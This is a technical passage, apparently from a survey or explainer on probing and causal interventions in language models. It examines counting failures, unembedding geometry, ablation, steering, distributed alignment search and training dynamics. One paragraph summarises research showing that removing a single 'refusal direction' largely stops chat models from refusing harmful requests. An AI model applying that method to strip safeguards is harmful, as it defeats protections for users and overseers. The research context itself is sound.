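One possible cause is the fitting method. Garcia used ridge regression for the main repair, and ridge regression is a form of least squares, which handles classes in the middle of a line badly. Suppose three counts lie at −1, 0 and 1 along one direction, and least squares fits a score for each count with a target of 1 when that count is correct and 0 otherwise. At position z, the scores for the outer counts are 1/3 − z/2 and 1/3 + z/2, but the score for the middle count is 1/3 everywhere, so it is never strictly the highest. Training the nine rows by gradient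 descent instead raised accuracy from 56.7% to 67.5% in a repeat of the experiment.

The prompts probably contribute as well. In the item-counting task, 84% of the variance in the final states was between prompts with the same count, compared with 56% for list length, where every prompt has the same simple format. Nine rows must be insensitive to all that variation to pick out the count.

### From choosing a digit to writing one

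Garcia also let the model write freely, using *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes its top-ranked token, and scored the first number within eight tokens. The unmodified model scored 25.5% and almost always wrote a digit. With the retrained rows, the model scored 0% and never wrote a digit within the limit.

So the repair removed digits that the model would otherwise have written. Fitting rows to tell digits apart does not make any digit's logit higher than that of a space or a word. Garcia separated these two requirements by doubling the length of the original digit rows without changing their directions. Accuracy over the whole vocabulary rose from 0% to 26.5%, almost the same as the 26.8% when only digits were allowed. The original rows had been too short for digits to get the highest logit, and their directions limited how often the correct digit's logit was higher than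 the other digits'.

Garcia then trained the nine rows to beat the leading non-digit token by a margin. With these rows, the right digit ranked first in the whole vocabulary 60.3% of the time. Greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token, so it should begin a free answer with the right digit about as often on the same prompts. The 0% result therefore reflects how Garcia trained the first set of rows, and it overstates the limits of changing the output layer. Even so, 60.3% is far below what changes to earlier layers achieved.

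### Changing what reaches the output layer

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a trainable correction to a weight matrix and keeps the original weights fixed. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer parameters than the full matrix. Garcia applied it to the matrices that produce queries and values in every attention layer. A head compares the query at the current position with a "key" at each available position, and this comparison sets how much weight that position's value gets. Changing queries and values therefore changes both which positions the head draws from and what information it takes from them.

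With 7.67 million trainable parameters, the adapted model reached 91.7% over the whole vocabulary, compared with 60.3% for the nine rows. In free generation, an adapted model trained and tested on a mixture of item counting, letter counting and addition scored 83.1% ± 7.2% across five runs. The same weights scored about 95 to 97% on item counting alone.

The adapters left the original digit rows unchanged, so those rows can output the count if they receive a suitable final state. This is the best evidence that the output rows are only part of the problem. Training can reduce the mismatch between the final state and the rows by changing either one, but changing the state worked better.

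The count probe at layer 2 also stayed nearly perpendicular to the digit rows after this repair, with a cosine of 0.0089 before adaptation and 0.0070 after it. At layer 35, the probe's R² rose from 0.974 to 0.998. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 9 and errors are normally distributed, an R² of 0.974 means that rounding gives the right count about 77% of the time. A weaker signal at the end of the network may therefore explain some of the gap between the layer-2 probe and the model's answers.

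Garcia uses the logit lens to argue that the adapters work by making the digit readable to the output layer. At layer 35, the correct digit's median rank among about 152,000 tokens improved from 55,980 to 1. A comparison of different adapters, with one run each, complicates this account:

| Adapted weights | Accuracy in free generation | Correct digit's rank at layer 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
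| Queries | 67.0% | 14 |
| Keys | 49.5% | 1 |
| Values | 68.0% | 229 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 96.0% | 3,384 |

The best rank occurs with the lowest accuracy, and the worst rank with the highest. Garcia had expected intervening on queries and values to work best, and reports that the result surprised him. In his interpretation, the feed-forward adapters add general capacity, while the attention adapters correct the route to the output.

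A more basic problem is that the ranks conflict with another test of the unmodified model. In that test, the correct digit ranked between 9th and 93rd, depending on the count, rather than around 56,000th. If the lens reads the output of the last block at the last token, its ranking is the model's own ranking of possible next tokens, so the two results must come from different states or different prompts. "Layer 35" may mean the state before the final block, since some software counts the embedding as layer 0. The last feed-forward block could then write the digit after the point where the lens is applied, which would explain how a model scores 96% with a rank of 3,384.

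### How much depends on the question format

Qwen3-8B's accuracy before any repair varies with the prompt and the scoring rule:

| Prompt and scoring rule | Unmodified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, best digit as the next token | 11.3% |
| Plain prompt, first number within eight tokens | 38.8% |
| Chat format, first token only | 22.0% |
| Chat format, after writing out its reasoning | 91% |
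| Natural-language prompts in chat format, first number within 15 tokens | 88.7% |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that part of the failure comes from the token position where Garcia looks for the answer. The model's top-ranked next token was never a digit in the 600 prompts of the main test, and the main competitors included spaces and line breaks. If the model is about to write a space and then a number, it uses the state at the last prompt token to predict the space. Measuring the count's angle one token later, just before the model writes the number, would test this. Token position would not explain the whole discrepancy, because 38.8% is still far below the probe's accuracy.

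The size of the repair varies too. An earlier test of the nine rows on Qwen3-8B gave 93.8% accuracy on held-out prompts, against 60.7% in the main comparison. Retrained rows reached 92.0% in Mistral-7B but 31.4% in Pythia-410M. Rows trained on natural-language prompts did not help on synthetic ones, where accuracy was 20.7% before training and 18.0% after. The count probes for the two formats had a cosine of 0.114, so describing the whole model as having a single "count direction" is an oversimplification. Noël found something similar for evaluation awareness.

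Garcia limits the claim to tasks where the model already encodes the answer when the prompt ends. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, probes recovered almost nothing (R² of at most 0.016), so there was no hidden answer to redirect. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the code is public.

### What other counting studies find

*The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, is the closest parallel. It reports that the digit vectors of the unembedding are orthogonal to the count subspace in six models, and that the count remains linearly readable through the final layer. A low-rank correction to the unembedding, guided by a probe, improved single-digit counting by up to 80%. These results support the same geometry in more models. As a causal test, the correction has the same weakness as the nine-row repair, because a correction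 built from a probe can succeed wherever the probe does.

Several other studies attribute more of the failure to the late layers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word. Across the models, probes at the word's last token were more than 80% accurate at most layers. They compared token positions in Qwen2.5-3B and found that accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model answers, so some information was lost before it reached that token.

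Datta and colleagues also found that the final layers shifted probability towards a default answer. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%. They call the components responsible a "negative circuit" that suppresses the correct count. But they measured this shift only on prompts the model got wrong, where some part of the model must have favoured the wrong answer by the end. Measuring it on prompts the model got right would show whether these components suppress correct counts in particular or push every answer towards the default.

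*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* cites Garcia's result and looks separately at the lists that each of its seven models miscounted. On those lists, probes recovered the true length in 85 to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for shuffled labels. Probes for the model's answer were right in only 40 to 76%. In Qwen2.5-32B, the logit lens showed the correct digit gaining probability in the middle layers and losing it later. The read-out's digit rows could therefore pick up the count in the middle layers, which would be unexpected if the count were always at right angles to them.

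Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B often replaced an odd length with a nearby even one, while Llama 3.1 70B usually counted too low. Reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward block corrected about 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen2.5-32B but only 5.5% in Gemma, so models that make the same mistake may need different repairs. Even in Qwen2.5-32B, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

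Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, describe a different geometric fault in two models of about 30 billion parameters. Near the output, the average states for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts. Suppressing late feed-forward blocks improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing it on low ones. Such crowding could cause errors whatever the angle between the count direction and the digit rows, because a small disturbance can turn one count into the next.

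Models that count objects in images show a similar gap between what a probe can recover and what the model answers. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) fitted one set of probes to the true count and another to the model's own answer in four vision-language models. For the non-linear probes, the two sets read from nearly orthogonal subspaces. This result doesn't measure the angle between either set and the output rows.

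El-Shangiti and colleagues then changed the models' internal states. They took the probe's weight vector for the true count, subtracted its vector for the model's answer, and added the result to the state at the probe's best layer. Accuracy rose over a broad range of strengths, whereas adding random directions lowered it. Later layers in these models must therefore respond to the added direction, even though they had not produced the right answer without it. The method requires knowing the true count in advance, so it serves to test the model rather than to improve its counting.

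Replacing the output rows does not always work. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested several output layers on language models during training, and none closed the gap for comparing numbers or for one kind of grammatical agreement. In those tasks, part of the problem must lie in the states that reach the output layer, or in information that a linear read-out cannot use.

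## Testing whether the model uses the direction a probe found

Garcia's probes read counts that the model failed to output. A model may also answer correctly but compute the answer from directions other than the ones a probe reads. The probe can be equally accurate whether or not the model uses the probe's directions, so researchers test for use by changing the model's state as it runs and checking the effect on the answer.

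### Removing, adding and swapping

The weakest test is *ablation*, which removes the state's component along a direction. For a direction v of length 1,

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

If the answers stay the same, the model may not use the direction. But the stream may also contain the same information elsewhere, or later layers may rebuild it. If v is a probe vector, removing it can even leave most of the concept in place, as in the two-dimensional example with the nuisance at 10 degrees.

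A fall in accuracy is ambiguous too. If the component normally lies between 40 and 60, setting it to zero gives later layers a state unlike any they processed in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the component with its average over many prompts (mean ablation) reduces this risk.

*Steering* adds to the direction instead:

h′ = h + αv.

If researchers add α times the probe's direction to an activation, they can predict which way the answer should move, because the activation now contains more of the concept. In the three-dimensional toy model, adding 4 along the count axis turns a count of 3 into a count of 7, and after one more block the output changes from "few" to "many". A large α can cause responses that natural values never would, so researchers check α against the normal range of values along the direction and compare its effect with that of random vectors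 of the same length.

A *swap* takes the new value from another prompt. If h_b is the state for the base prompt and h_s the state for a source prompt, then

h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v.

The model produced the new value, so the component stays within its natural range. The researcher can also often predict the exact answer. Suppose a model correctly answers 99 when asked for the number of days between March 15th and June 22nd. The source prompt asks about April 4th and August 1st, which are 119 days apart. If v carries the start date, the swap should change the model's answer to the first question to 79, the number of days between April 4th and June 22nd. General damage is unlikely to produce that number, and copying the source prompt's answer would give 119.

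With two coordinates, v might be (0.6, 0.8), and the component along v might equal the day of the year. A base state of (50, 55) then has component 74, for March 15th, and a source state of (90, 50) has component 94, for April 4th. The difference is 20, so the swap adds 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (12, 16) to the base state and gives (62, 71). The component along v is now 94, and the component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 7.

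### Distributed alignment search

When a swap along a probe vector fails, the model may still use the concept along some other direction. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for such a direction by learning from the results of swaps.

The researcher starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate variable, such as the start date, and chooses a number of dimensions k. The researcher then builds many pairs of prompts and works out the answer that each swap should produce. If U is a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular unit vectors, the swap gives

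h\* = h_b + UᵀU(h_s − h_b),

and DAS picks the U that minimises

−Σ log p(y\* | base prompt with h\* in place of h_b).

The sum is over the pairs, and y\* is the predicted answer, which is 79 in the example. Gradient descent adjusts U while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual score is the share of unseen pairs for which the model outputs y\*.

### Days between two dates

In their study of date questions, Fadnavis and colleagues compare a probe with a subspace they say they found with DAS. Unlike the method above, their search removes the subspace during training and never swaps it between prompts. Their printed algorithm minimises the model's loss on the correct answer, which would find a subspace the model doesn't need. But they report final losses of around −105, and this kind of loss can't be negative. Elsewhere they describe the search as maximising the effect of ablation, so they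 presumably reversed the sign and looked for the four dimensions whose removal increases the loss most.

Their probe estimates the sine and cosine of the day of the year from Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which is 2,304 numbers wide. Its R² reached 0.996 at layer 20 and was 0.981 at layer 1, where they ran the removal tests. They trained the search on 232 questions and tested it on 100 others. The table compares it with other subspaces at the same layer.

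| Subspace removed | Mean angle to the subspace from the search | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 0° | 42 |
| Four main principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Four main directions of the loss gradient | 85.3° | 6 |
| Date probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Random | 88.0° | 0.04 |
| Found with LEACE | 86.8° | −1 (accuracy rose) |

The mean angle between random subspaces can be estimated as arccos √(k/d), which is 87.6° for k = 4 and d = 2,304. Fadnavis and colleagues often give the chance value as 88.3°, which is the result for k = 2. With either value, the probe is about as far from the search's subspace as a random subspace would be.

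The angle is a poor predictor of the effect of removing a subspace, though. The principal components and the LEACE subspace lie at almost the same angle, but removing the principal components causes a drop of 18.5 points, while removing the LEACE subspace causes none. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that a large angle limits the damage, but they assume that the output depends only on the causal subspace and that the states vary equally in every direction. At this layer, the average states for the 365 days have a participation ratio of 11.5. Removing the few directions with the most variance therefore changes the state far more than it would if the variance were equal in every direction.

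They also give a reason to expect the two subspaces to differ. A probe's weights depend only on the covariance of the states and their covariance with the date. The most damaging direction depends on the gradient g, which measures how the output changes with a small change in each coordinate. For small changes, this direction would be the leading eigenvector of the average of ggᵀ if the states varied equally in every direction. There is therefore no reason for the two directions to be the same, though they aren't necessarily at right angles.

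### The damage ratio

The angle can't establish whether the model uses a direction, so Fadnavis and colleagues add a specificity ratio. It divides the accuracy lost by removing a subspace by the average accuracy lost by removing random subspaces of the same dimension. For the subspace the search found, the ratio is 42/0.04 = 1,050.

That ratio is very imprecise. The average loss from 25 random subspaces was 0.04 points with a standard error of 0.19, so the true average could be zero, and the ratio has no upper confidence limit. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, random removals had no measurable effect, which makes the ratio meaningless. The accuracy lost was 44, 42, 51 and 45 points in four models from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which shows no clear trend, although Fadnavis and colleagues interpret the ratio's rise across models as a sign that the gap widens with scale. The difference between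 the two losses is safer to report than their ratio.

The random subspaces are also a weak control, because removing one takes away about 4% of the state's length, while removing the subspace found by the search takes away 19%. Removing a four-dimensional version of the probe takes away 3%, which partly explains its small effect. A stricter control would use unrelated subspaces that remove the same share of the length.

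### What the model lost

The model still uses the dates even though the probe failed the removal test, since its correct answers depend on them. It could work from the month and the day of the month separately, without needing the sine and cosine of the day of the year. Removing the sine and cosine would leave "March" and "15" readable. Wording may also matter, because Fadnavis and colleagues fitted the probe to ten templates for each day of the year but tested removal on separate questions about two dates. Noël's directions depended heavily on wording.

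It is also unclear what information the search's subspace carries. When it was removed, none of the model's answers began with a number, so the model may have lost information about what kind of answer to give. The features most closely aligned with the subspace at layer 1 respond to forms of the verb "to be". The subspace accounted for 13.0% of the state's squared length at the space after a month's name and 11.3% at the final "is", but only about 5% at the month names.

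Other tests suggest that the effect is fairly specific to dates. Removing the subspace had no effect on 80 addition prompts or on 80 prompts that asked for the next number in a sequence. On 80 prompts about what remains after taking away some items, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. The subspace transferred only partly to differently worded date questions, where accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%.

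Fadnavis and colleagues repeated the procedure on two other tasks. In single-digit addition, removing the subspace found by the search lowered accuracy from 100% to 32%, while removing the probe's direction had no effect. For positions on a number line, removing the subspace lowered accuracy from 20% to zero, while removing the probe's direction raised it by 6 points. The probe's R² was 1.0 in both tasks, but this is weak evidence unless it was measured on unseen prompts, because the probe has 2,304 weights and the tasks used 25 and 60 prompts.

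### A date probe on an untrained network

The same study fitted the date probe to Pythia 1.4B at several points in training. R² was already 0.956 before the first step, when all the weights were random, and it was 0.998 at the end.

A random network still gives each token its own vector, so a probe can tell "March" from "April" without any learned knowledge of the calendar. Recognising the month is enough for a high score. If a probe identified the month perfectly and always estimated the average sine and cosine for that month, its R² would be

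(sin(π/12)/(π/12))² ≈ 0.977,

taking the twelve months as equal. That is already higher than the untrained network's score. The probe therefore needs no representation of time to reach 0.956, only a way to recognise words, which is also what control tasks measure.

Training still cut the unexplained share of the variation from 4.4% to 0.2%, a factor of 22 that is often easy to miss in R². Only that improvement could reflect learning, and testing whether the trained model uses it again requires an intervention.

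### Tracing the circuit behind a probe

Palit and colleagues removed the parts of the network that build a direction, rather than the direction itself. They replaced the feed-forward blocks with *transcoders*, trained substitutes that reproduce a block's output as a sum of a few active features. They could then trace how much each feature contributes to a chosen number later in the network. These contributions form an *attribution graph*.

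Researchers usually trace contributions to the logit of the next token. Palit and colleagues also traced contributions to a probe's score. For each prompt, they compared the two resulting graphs and sorted the features into those found only in the probe's graph, only in the output's graph, or in both. Then they removed each group in turn. The table shows how often this changed the model's top-ranked next token.

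| Probe and model | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 100% | 67% |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 100% | 17% |

For toxicity in Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3, while removing the output-only features left it at 101.8. For the reasoning probe, removing the output-only features changed the token in 92% of cases. Palit and colleagues conclude that the machinery that encodes the concept is separate from the machinery that produces the output.

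Part of this separation follows from the choice of groups. The probe-only group leaves out every feature that the tracing method linked to the next token, so if the method works, removing the group should rarely change that token. Removing the shared features is a better test of whether the parts of the model that build the concept also affect the output. This lowered Gemma's toxicity score to 36.5, slightly further than removing the probe-only features did, and changed 38% of the tokens. For truthfulness, it lowered the score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed 67% of the tokens. Much of what builds these concepts in Gemma therefore also contributes to the next token.

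The Llama results for truthfulness provide little evidence, because the probe was little better than chance at that layer and removing the probe-only features barely changed its score. The comparison also lacks a control that removes the same number of random features, which would show how easily the top token changes. The next word of a sentence may not depend on whether the sentence is toxic, so a better test would use a task that depends on toxicity, such as deciding whether to remove a comment.

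The graphs are more informative about where a probe's accuracy comes from. A non-linear model given 35 measures of a graph's structure predicted the accuracy of probes for Gemma's layers and concepts with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.33 for a linear model. More accurate probes tended to have graphs in which a few strong features had most of the influence. The graphs describe the computation leading up to the probe, so they don't show what later layers do with the result.

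### Directions that do change behaviour

Some directions found by probing or by comparing averages have large effects on the output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied refusal, which depends on whether a request is harmful. In 13 open chat models, they subtracted the mean state for harmless requests from the mean state for harmful ones. In the removal test, removing this direction throughout the network largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. In the steering test, adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

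In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark steered models along directions that separate true statements from false ones. Steering along the difference of means changed the models' judgements more effectively than steering along a logistic probe's weights, even though both directions classified statements about equally well. This is likely because the difference of means is a pattern and the probe's weights are a filter.

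Probe weights can also be used for steering. El-Shangiti and colleagues used them to steer vision-language models towards the right count. In the date study, strengthening a feature aligned with the probe filled Gemma's output with the names of months. That feature can therefore affect the output when it is strong enough, although removing the probe's subspace hardly changes the model's answers about durations.

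The date study therefore doesn't show that models generally don't use the directions probes find. A failed removal test is most informative when the vector estimates the concept direction, the removal eliminates much of the concept's variation, and the model cannot perform the chosen behaviour successfully without the concept.

### Dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a search for a subspace can find one where a swap produces the predicted answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three internal numbers. It copies the input x to the first and third and leaves the second at zero. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it always equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the pathway through the second is dormant because that number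 is always zero.

For an input of 3 the state is (3, 0, 3), and for an input of 7 it is (7, 0, 7). Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) adds (2, 2, 0) to the first state and gives (5, 2, 3). The output is now 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, as if the direction carried the input. But the output changed only because the swap made the second number nonzero, by an amount set by the difference between the first numbers of the two states. The third number, which alone determines the output in the unmodified network, stayed the same.

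They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in sentences where the model has to choose which of two people receives something. Swapping along one direction inside a feed-forward layer changed the chosen name, while swapping the layer's entire activation had almost no effect on the choice. Similarly, in the toy network, swapping both of the first two numbers gives (7, 0, 3) and leaves the output at 3.

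A removal test can go wrong in the same way. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0) from (3, 0, 3) leaves (1.5, −1.5, 3), and the output falls from 3 to 0. Removing the third number, the real pathway, also gives 0, so the test doesn't distinguish the two. A search for the most damaging direction is even more misleading, because in this network it would return a mixture of them, roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), whose removal changes the output from 3 to about −3.2.

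The date study shows signs of such overshooting. Removing all four dimensions together raised the model's loss by about 69, while the increases from removing them one at a time add up to only 1.16. Fadnavis and colleagues see this as evidence that the four directions work as a unit. But a model with no information, spreading its probability evenly over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, would have a loss of about 12.5. An increase of 69 means that the altered state pushed the model strongly away from the correct answer, rather than just making it forget the dates.

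Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also rejects intuitive explanations. A concept spread over many coordinates will often have some part that later weights ignore, and this alone doesn't make the concept direction spurious. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their swaps. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace swaps, and they describe a successful one at a place where earlier circuit analysis had located the information.

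The exchange suggests several checks. Swapping the subspace should produce the predicted answers on new prompts and new wordings. Swapping the whole component that contains it should have an effect at least comparable to swapping the subspace alone. The altered states should resemble states that occur naturally, which (5, 2, 3) does not, because the second number is always zero in normal use. Evidence from another method should also indicate that the information is in the same place.

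Fadnavis and colleagues have some evidence of this last kind. They found attention heads in Gemma that match dates about 30 or 61 days (one or two months) apart, and removing the top ten lowered accuracy by 17.2 points. However, the strength of a head's date pattern had almost no correlation (0.035) with its importance in a separate causal analysis. The same scan flagged 133 heads in the untrained Pythia network and 62 in the trained one. Repeated searches found similar four-dimensional subspaces, but a search for maximum damage could find the same dormant pathway every time. Swapping the subspace between two date questions would be a more direct test, because the model would have to output a specific new number of days.

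## Why training can leave the angle at ninety degrees

Garcia argues that training leaves the output rows at ninety degrees to a concept direction because orthogonality is "a stable fixed point of the training dynamics". Training could otherwise have turned the rows towards the direction, whether or not the model uses it through its later layers. For example, if Qwen3-8B's internal state gives the number of cats almost exactly, turning the digit rows towards the count looks like an easy way to lower the prediction error.

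"Stable" could mean three things. A force may return a row to 90 degrees whenever it moves away. Or there may be no force, so the row stays at its random starting point, which in 4,096 dimensions is already close to a right angle. Finally, leaving 90 degrees may raise the loss by disturbing other computations that share the residual stream. Oskin makes an argument of this third kind, which concerns the whole network. The first two are claims about the force on a single output row, and that force has a simple formula.

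### The force on one row

For one token of training text, a language model's loss is −log p_y, where y is the token that comes next and p_y is the probability the model gave it. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. The logit of token t is wₜ·h, where wₜ is the token's unembedding row and h is the normalised final state. Differentiating the loss through the softmax and averaging over the training text gives the gradient for that row:

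E[(pₜ − 1{y = t})h].

Here E means the average, and 1{y = t} is 1 if t comes next and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves t's row against the gradient, so the row moves towards the state in proportion to 1 − pₜ when t is the correct token, and away from it in proportion to pₜ when another token is correct.

Let c be a concept direction of length 1 and let s = c·h be the state's coordinate along it. The force on the row in that direction is

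Fₜ = E[(1{y = t} − pₜ)s].

The bracket is the model's prediction error for token t. If these errors average to zero, Fₜ is the covariance between the error and the concept's coordinate, so it is zero when the two are uncorrelated. The angle between wₜ and c affects Fₜ only through the predictions pₜ.

A row that is orthogonal to a concept can still be subject to a force towards it. Suppose s is +1 in half the texts and −1 in the other half, and the token "7" follows exactly when s is +1. If the row for "7" is orthogonal to c and nothing else distinguishes the texts, the model gives "7" a probability of 0.5 every time. The force towards c is then ½ × 0.5 × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.5, so the row turns towards c at the first step. If "7" instead followed half the texts of each kind, the force would be zero.

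### Garcia's fixed point

Garcia argues that the gradient pushes a digit's row towards the average state over all the places where that digit comes next. Most of those places are dates, ordinals and list items, not answers to counting questions, so Garcia expects the average to be orthogonal to the count direction. Once the row is orthogonal too, according to Garcia, the derivative of the loss along the count direction is about zero, so the row stays orthogonal.

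The last step does not follow, as the example with "7" shows. The derivative is zero when the error is uncorrelated with the count, and whether it is uncorrelated depends on the training text.

The claim about the training text is more plausible, but it leaves out that training also pushes the rows away from states where the model wrongly expects the digit. It also treats a small share of counting contexts as zero. Numbered lists are an awkward example, because the number of items so far determines the next digit. They would push the rows towards the count direction if the model used the same direction for list items and cats. It may not, since Garcia's count probes for two prompt formats were nearly orthogonal to each other.

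Unembedding rows left at their random starting values would be nearly orthogonal to the count direction, so the right angle may not be learned. Garcia also infers that it is learned, because the models he tested do not share weights between the unembedding and the input embedding.

### What pulls a row back

A stable fixed point needs something that returns the row after a disturbance. Garcia's argument has no such term, but the loss supplies one. As the row gains a component along c, the force in that direction falls at the rate

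H = E[pₜ(1 − pₜ)s²],

which is the curvature of the loss and is never negative. More generally, if the states stay fixed, the loss is *convex* in the output weights: it forms a single bowl with no separate dips where gradient descent could get stuck. A right angle therefore can't be a trap. If the digit rows have settled at 90 degrees, the count gives them no further help in predicting digits in the training text.

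The curvature comes from places where a digit is plausible for reasons unrelated to the count. Suppose a text about cats reaches a date. If the row for "7" had a component along the count direction, the number of cats mentioned so far would affect the probability of "7" in the date. This would add error, so training shrinks the component.

The curvature of the loss can be very small, though. Garcia measured the total probability of the digits 1 to 9 at the end of 400 prompts that covered counting, arithmetic and random text. It was at most 1.5% in every category. Split evenly, that gives each digit about 0.17%, which makes pₜ(1 − pₜ) 150 times smaller than it would be at a probability of 50%. In contexts where no digit could follow, training exerts almost no force in any direction.

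*Weight decay* shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. It pulls the row's component along c toward zero with a strength of λ times that component, where λ is the strength of the decay. Decay alone leaves the angle unchanged because it shrinks every component in the same proportion. The angle changes only because updates from prediction errors restore the useful components. For example, if c is the first axis, a row of (0.3, 1) is 73 degrees from it. If decay halves the first component while these updates keep the second at 1, the angle grows to 81 degrees.

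A restoring force would gradually remove the component along c that a row had by chance at the start, so the cosines should end up smaller than those of random directions. Without a restoring force, they should stay at the chance level. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia's equivalence test could not distinguish them from chance, which fits the absence of a force better. This evidence is weak because training on small batches of text keeps adding random components, which can mask a restoring force. The below-chance cosine in Qwen3-14B could easily be luck.

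### A one-variable illustration

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a concept should determine the next token in a share ε of training contexts and is irrelevant in the others. Let w be the row's component along the concept direction, and let g be the average force towards the concept in the contexts where it matters. For small w, the total force is

εg − (H + λ)w,

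and it vanishes at

w\* = εg/(H + λ).

The table uses g = 0.25 and H + λ = 0.15, and it assumes that the rest of the row has length 1.

| Share of contexts, ε | Resting component, w\* | Angle to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 89.99° |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 89.0° |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 80.5° |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 63.4° |

If the concept matters in one context out of 10,000, training leaves the row slightly off 90 degrees, but no measurement would detect the difference. The cosine is about 75 times smaller than the average of 0.0125 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The concept would have to matter in about 0.75% of contexts for the cosine to match that average. A near-right angle therefore needs no special mechanism if the concept rarely determines the next token.

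A row may also be at a right angle because it has not had time to turn. At a learning rate (step size) of 0.01, the row's distance to w\* halves about every 460 steps. If H + λ were 10,000 times smaller, halving it would take 4.6 million steps, but the Pythia models trained for only 143,000. In that case, with ε = 0.0001, the row would eventually settle 31 degrees from the concept, but a row that started at 90 degrees would only have reached 88 degrees when training stopped.

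The illustration treats H as a constant, but H changes as the model's predictions change. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models train with variants of Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. This can make a row change faster when its gradients are small but consistent. It helps less when the rare counting contexts share their weights with many noisier ones, because Adam rescales all of those gradients together. AdamW, a common variant, does not rescale the weight decay, which changes the balance between g and λ. The illustration's largest omission is that training moves the states as well as the rows.

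### Fine-tuning the digit rows

Garcia tested the account by training only the nine digit rows of Qwen3-8B, once on arithmetic prompts such as "3+4=7" and once on counting prompts. The states stayed fixed, so the convex analysis applies. Before training, the model answered 24.5% of the counting prompts correctly.

| Training prompts | Size of cosine before | Size of cosine after | Counting accuracy after |
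|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.0087 | 0.0096 | 18.0% |
| Counting | 0.0074 | 0.0280 | 51.5% |

The arithmetic training lasted 3,000 steps, until the loss had stopped falling. It trained the rows on many digits but barely changed the cosine. Garcia concludes that the rarity of digits that depend on a count can explain the right angle, but the rarity of digits in general can't. The force formula supports this, because the next digit in an arithmetic prompt depends on the sum, so the prediction error need not be correlated with the count coordinate.

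The counting result also contradicts Garcia's claim that orthogonality makes the derivative zero, because training moved those rows even though they started at 89.6 degrees from the count probe.

After training, the digit rows had a cosine of only 0.0280 with the probe, which is an angle of 88.4 degrees and about twice the chance value, yet accuracy doubled. (Garcia calls the rise in the cosine 3.2-fold, but the values before and after training give 3.8-fold.) The cosine may have stayed small partly because he measured it against a ridge probe's weights, which are a filter. If the model starts with about the same probability for a digit on every prompt, the first training steps move that digit's row along the difference between the mean state for its count and the overall mean state. That difference is a pattern, so a row can turn a long way towards the concept direction and still be almost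 orthogonal to the probe.

The experiment does not show whether a restoring force exists, because counting prompts would turn the rows with or without one. A better test would be to start with the rows after counting training, keep the other weights fixed and resume training on ordinary text. The cosine would fall back from 0.0280 if there were a restoring force and stay there otherwise.

### When the states move too

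In pretraining, the rows and all the layers change together. *Learning to Read Out* splits the change in a token's logit between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model) into three terms:

Δ(w·h) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

The model can therefore improve by changing its states to suit the rows. For one training token, the force on the final state is

w_y − Σᵥ pᵥwᵥ,

the correct token's row minus the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's predictions. If all the rows that matter in this sum are orthogonal to the count direction, the force has no component along it. Orthogonality does switch off a force in this case, and this may be the closest correct version of Garcia's argument. But the force it switches off acts on the state and not on the row. The state can also gain new information about the count along the digit rows themselves, without any change in the old direction.

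Garcia's attention adapters seem to have had that effect, since the model learned to output counts while the layer-2 probe stayed at right angles to the digit rows. In a separate experiment with adapters in every attention layer, the cosine rose to 0.052, about half the value Garcia found for features that the model does output.

An angle measured at layer 2 is also only indirectly related to the gradient on the read-out's rows, because that gradient depends on how much of the layer-2 direction remains at the final layer.

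### Starting at ninety degrees and ending at zero

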